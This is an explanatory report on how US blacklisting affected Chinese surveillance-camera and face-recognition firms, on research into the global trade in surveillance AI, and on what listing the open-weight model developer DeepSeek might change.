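In October 2019, the United States blacklisted eight Chinese technology companies over the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. They included Hikvision and Dahua, the world's two largest makers of surveillance cameras, and the face recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Unlike Sandvine, these companies had a huge home market that American officials could not close.

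Their annual reports give the following revenues, in billions of yuan.

| Year | Hikvision | Dahua | SenseTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49.8 | 23.7 | 1.9 |
| 2019 | 57.7 | 26.1 | 3.0 |
| 2020 | 63.5 | 26.5 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 81.4 | 32.8 | 4.7 |
| 2022 | 83.2 | 30.6 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 89.3 | 32.2 | 3.4 |
| 2024 | 92.5 | 32.2 | 3.8 |

The listing did not stop Hikvision's revenue from growing by 86% in six years, but it may have reduced the company's profit. Net profit fell from 16.8 billion yuan in 2021 to 12.0 billion in 2024, although sales rose. More expensive parts could explain some of the decline, but so could weak spending by Chinese local governments, which are among Hikvision's most important customers.

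The other causes are just as hard to separate. A ban on US federal agencies buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment took effect in August 2019, two months before the listing, and the pandemic began a few months after the listing. In 2020, the pandemic created demand for cameras that measure body temperature. In 2022, it disrupted business in China, and both Dahua and SenseTime shrank. SenseTime's decline is therefore poor evidence that the listing worked, especially since its revenue rose by more than half in the first two years after the listing.

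The listing did not stop American shops from stocking Hikvision cameras. Other measures reduced its foreign sales, such as the US decision in November 2022 to stop approving new models and Canada's order in June 2025 that Hikvision close its business there. Foreign sales made up a little over a quarter of its revenue at the time of the listing, so even losing the whole North American market would have left most of its revenue intact.

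Hikvision prepared by stockpiling, and its inventories roughly doubled during 2019, to about 11 billion yuan. It could also keep buying many parts made outside the United States, because the American rules usually cover a foreign-made part only if American content exceeds a quarter of its value. A 2020 measure aimed at Huawei may have disrupted Hikvision's supply more. Many Chinese cameras used processors designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, and the measure stopped foreign factories from using American technology to make them. Camera makers then turned to other Chinese and Taiwanese chip designers.

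The face recognition companies were more vulnerable to losing investors than to losing suppliers. Megvii applied in August 2019 to sell shares in Hong Kong, but the application lapsed the following year. SenseTime postponed its share sale in December 2021 when the US Treasury banned Americans from investing in it, then completed the sale later that month. The ban was separate from the entity listing.

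A better test would compare the listed companies with Uniview, another large Chinese camera maker, which the United States did not list until December 2024. The comparison would need to cover the prices and origin of each company's parts as well as its sales, since a company can keep its revenue up while paying more for worse parts.

### What listings do to suppliers

Economists have measured the effect on American suppliers more carefully. Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors found in 2024 that US export controls led affected American suppliers to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some the controls did not target. The suppliers did not replace these customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries, and they lost about $130 billion in combined market value.

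This suggests that a listing can also affect companies it doesn't name, because suppliers drop customers that resemble the listed ones. But the study covers many industries and focuses on the suppliers' losses. It doesn't show how well the Chinese customers replaced what they had lost, or whether the pressure led them to develop their own substitutes.

### Who sells face recognition to whom

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the trade itself. Its data cover 1,636 deals made between 2008 and 2021. The researchers began with the sources behind a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies it mentioned. To avoid relying only on a list designed to raise concern about surveillance, they added deals by companies from a commercial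 financial database. Software picked out possible deals, and research assistants checked them.

Among the 100 largest economies, China made 238 export deals with 83 countries, and the United States made 211 with 57. Those totals alone could just mean that China exports a lot of everything. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, such as those associated with robotics and genomics, using this equation:

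**Trade link = β₀ + β₁(China) + β₂(AI) + β₃(China × AI) + controls**

The trade link equals 1 if one country sold a given technology to another, and 0 otherwise. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The key coefficient, β₃, measures how much more China's exports lean towards surveillance AI than other countries' exports do. It was 0.474, or about 47 percentage points. The United States ranked second, at more than ten points lower.

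They also found that, compared with China's other advanced exports, its surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American surveillance AI showed no such pattern. The estimate for China is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 42 points, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

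China is far from the only seller, though. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the data had made 8.5 surveillance AI deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese suppliers, 0.8 with American ones, and the rest, nearly two-thirds, with suppliers from other countries. If China and the United States both refused such a government, it could still buy from other countries, although the number of deals is a poor measure of their size or quality.

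These governments also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. Purchases did not rise beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompted the increase. This timing matters because a six-month delay hurts a government that wants face recognition for current protests much more than one replacing old cameras on a schedule.

The study shows who is likely to supply a buyer that another supplier has refused, but it doesn't estimate the effect of any ban. Its data end in 2021, two years after Hikvision and SenseTime were blacklisted, and most of those two years fell during the pandemic. It also totals deals by the supplier's country, so if Hikvision lost a contract to a Chinese competitor that wasn't blacklisted, China's total would stay the same.

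The data on deals also come largely from company announcements. American companies might not announce sales to repressive governments, which would exaggerate the difference between the two countries. Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they compared China with the rest of the world excluding the United States, so American underreporting probably doesn't explain China's position.

### Listing the developer of an open-weight model

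In June 2026 Reuters reported that a US interagency committee had approved a plan the year before to add DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The Trump administration had held off because it feared worsening tensions with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). US officials accuse DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

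Blacklisting DeepSeek would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. A police force running DeepSeek-R1 could keep using it, and new users could still get it from the many people who have copies. American hosting companies could probably keep offering it, since they would not be supplying anything to DeepSeek. Some might drop it out of caution, though, as suppliers did in the study by Crosignani et al.

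A listing could affect future models by making computing power and software harder to get. Chip controls already do much of this, so the added effect might be small. A listing would also matter only for tasks that today's open models can't do, and they can already do most bulk reading of messages.

The United States has already put one open-weight developer, Z.ai (then called Zhipu), on the Entity List, in January 2025. About 17 months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the best open model at hacking. A listed company can therefore stay among the leading publishers of open weights, although Z.ai might have released a stronger model, or released it sooner, without the listing. If DeepSeek fell behind, a surveillance agency could download a model from Z.ai or Moonshot instead.
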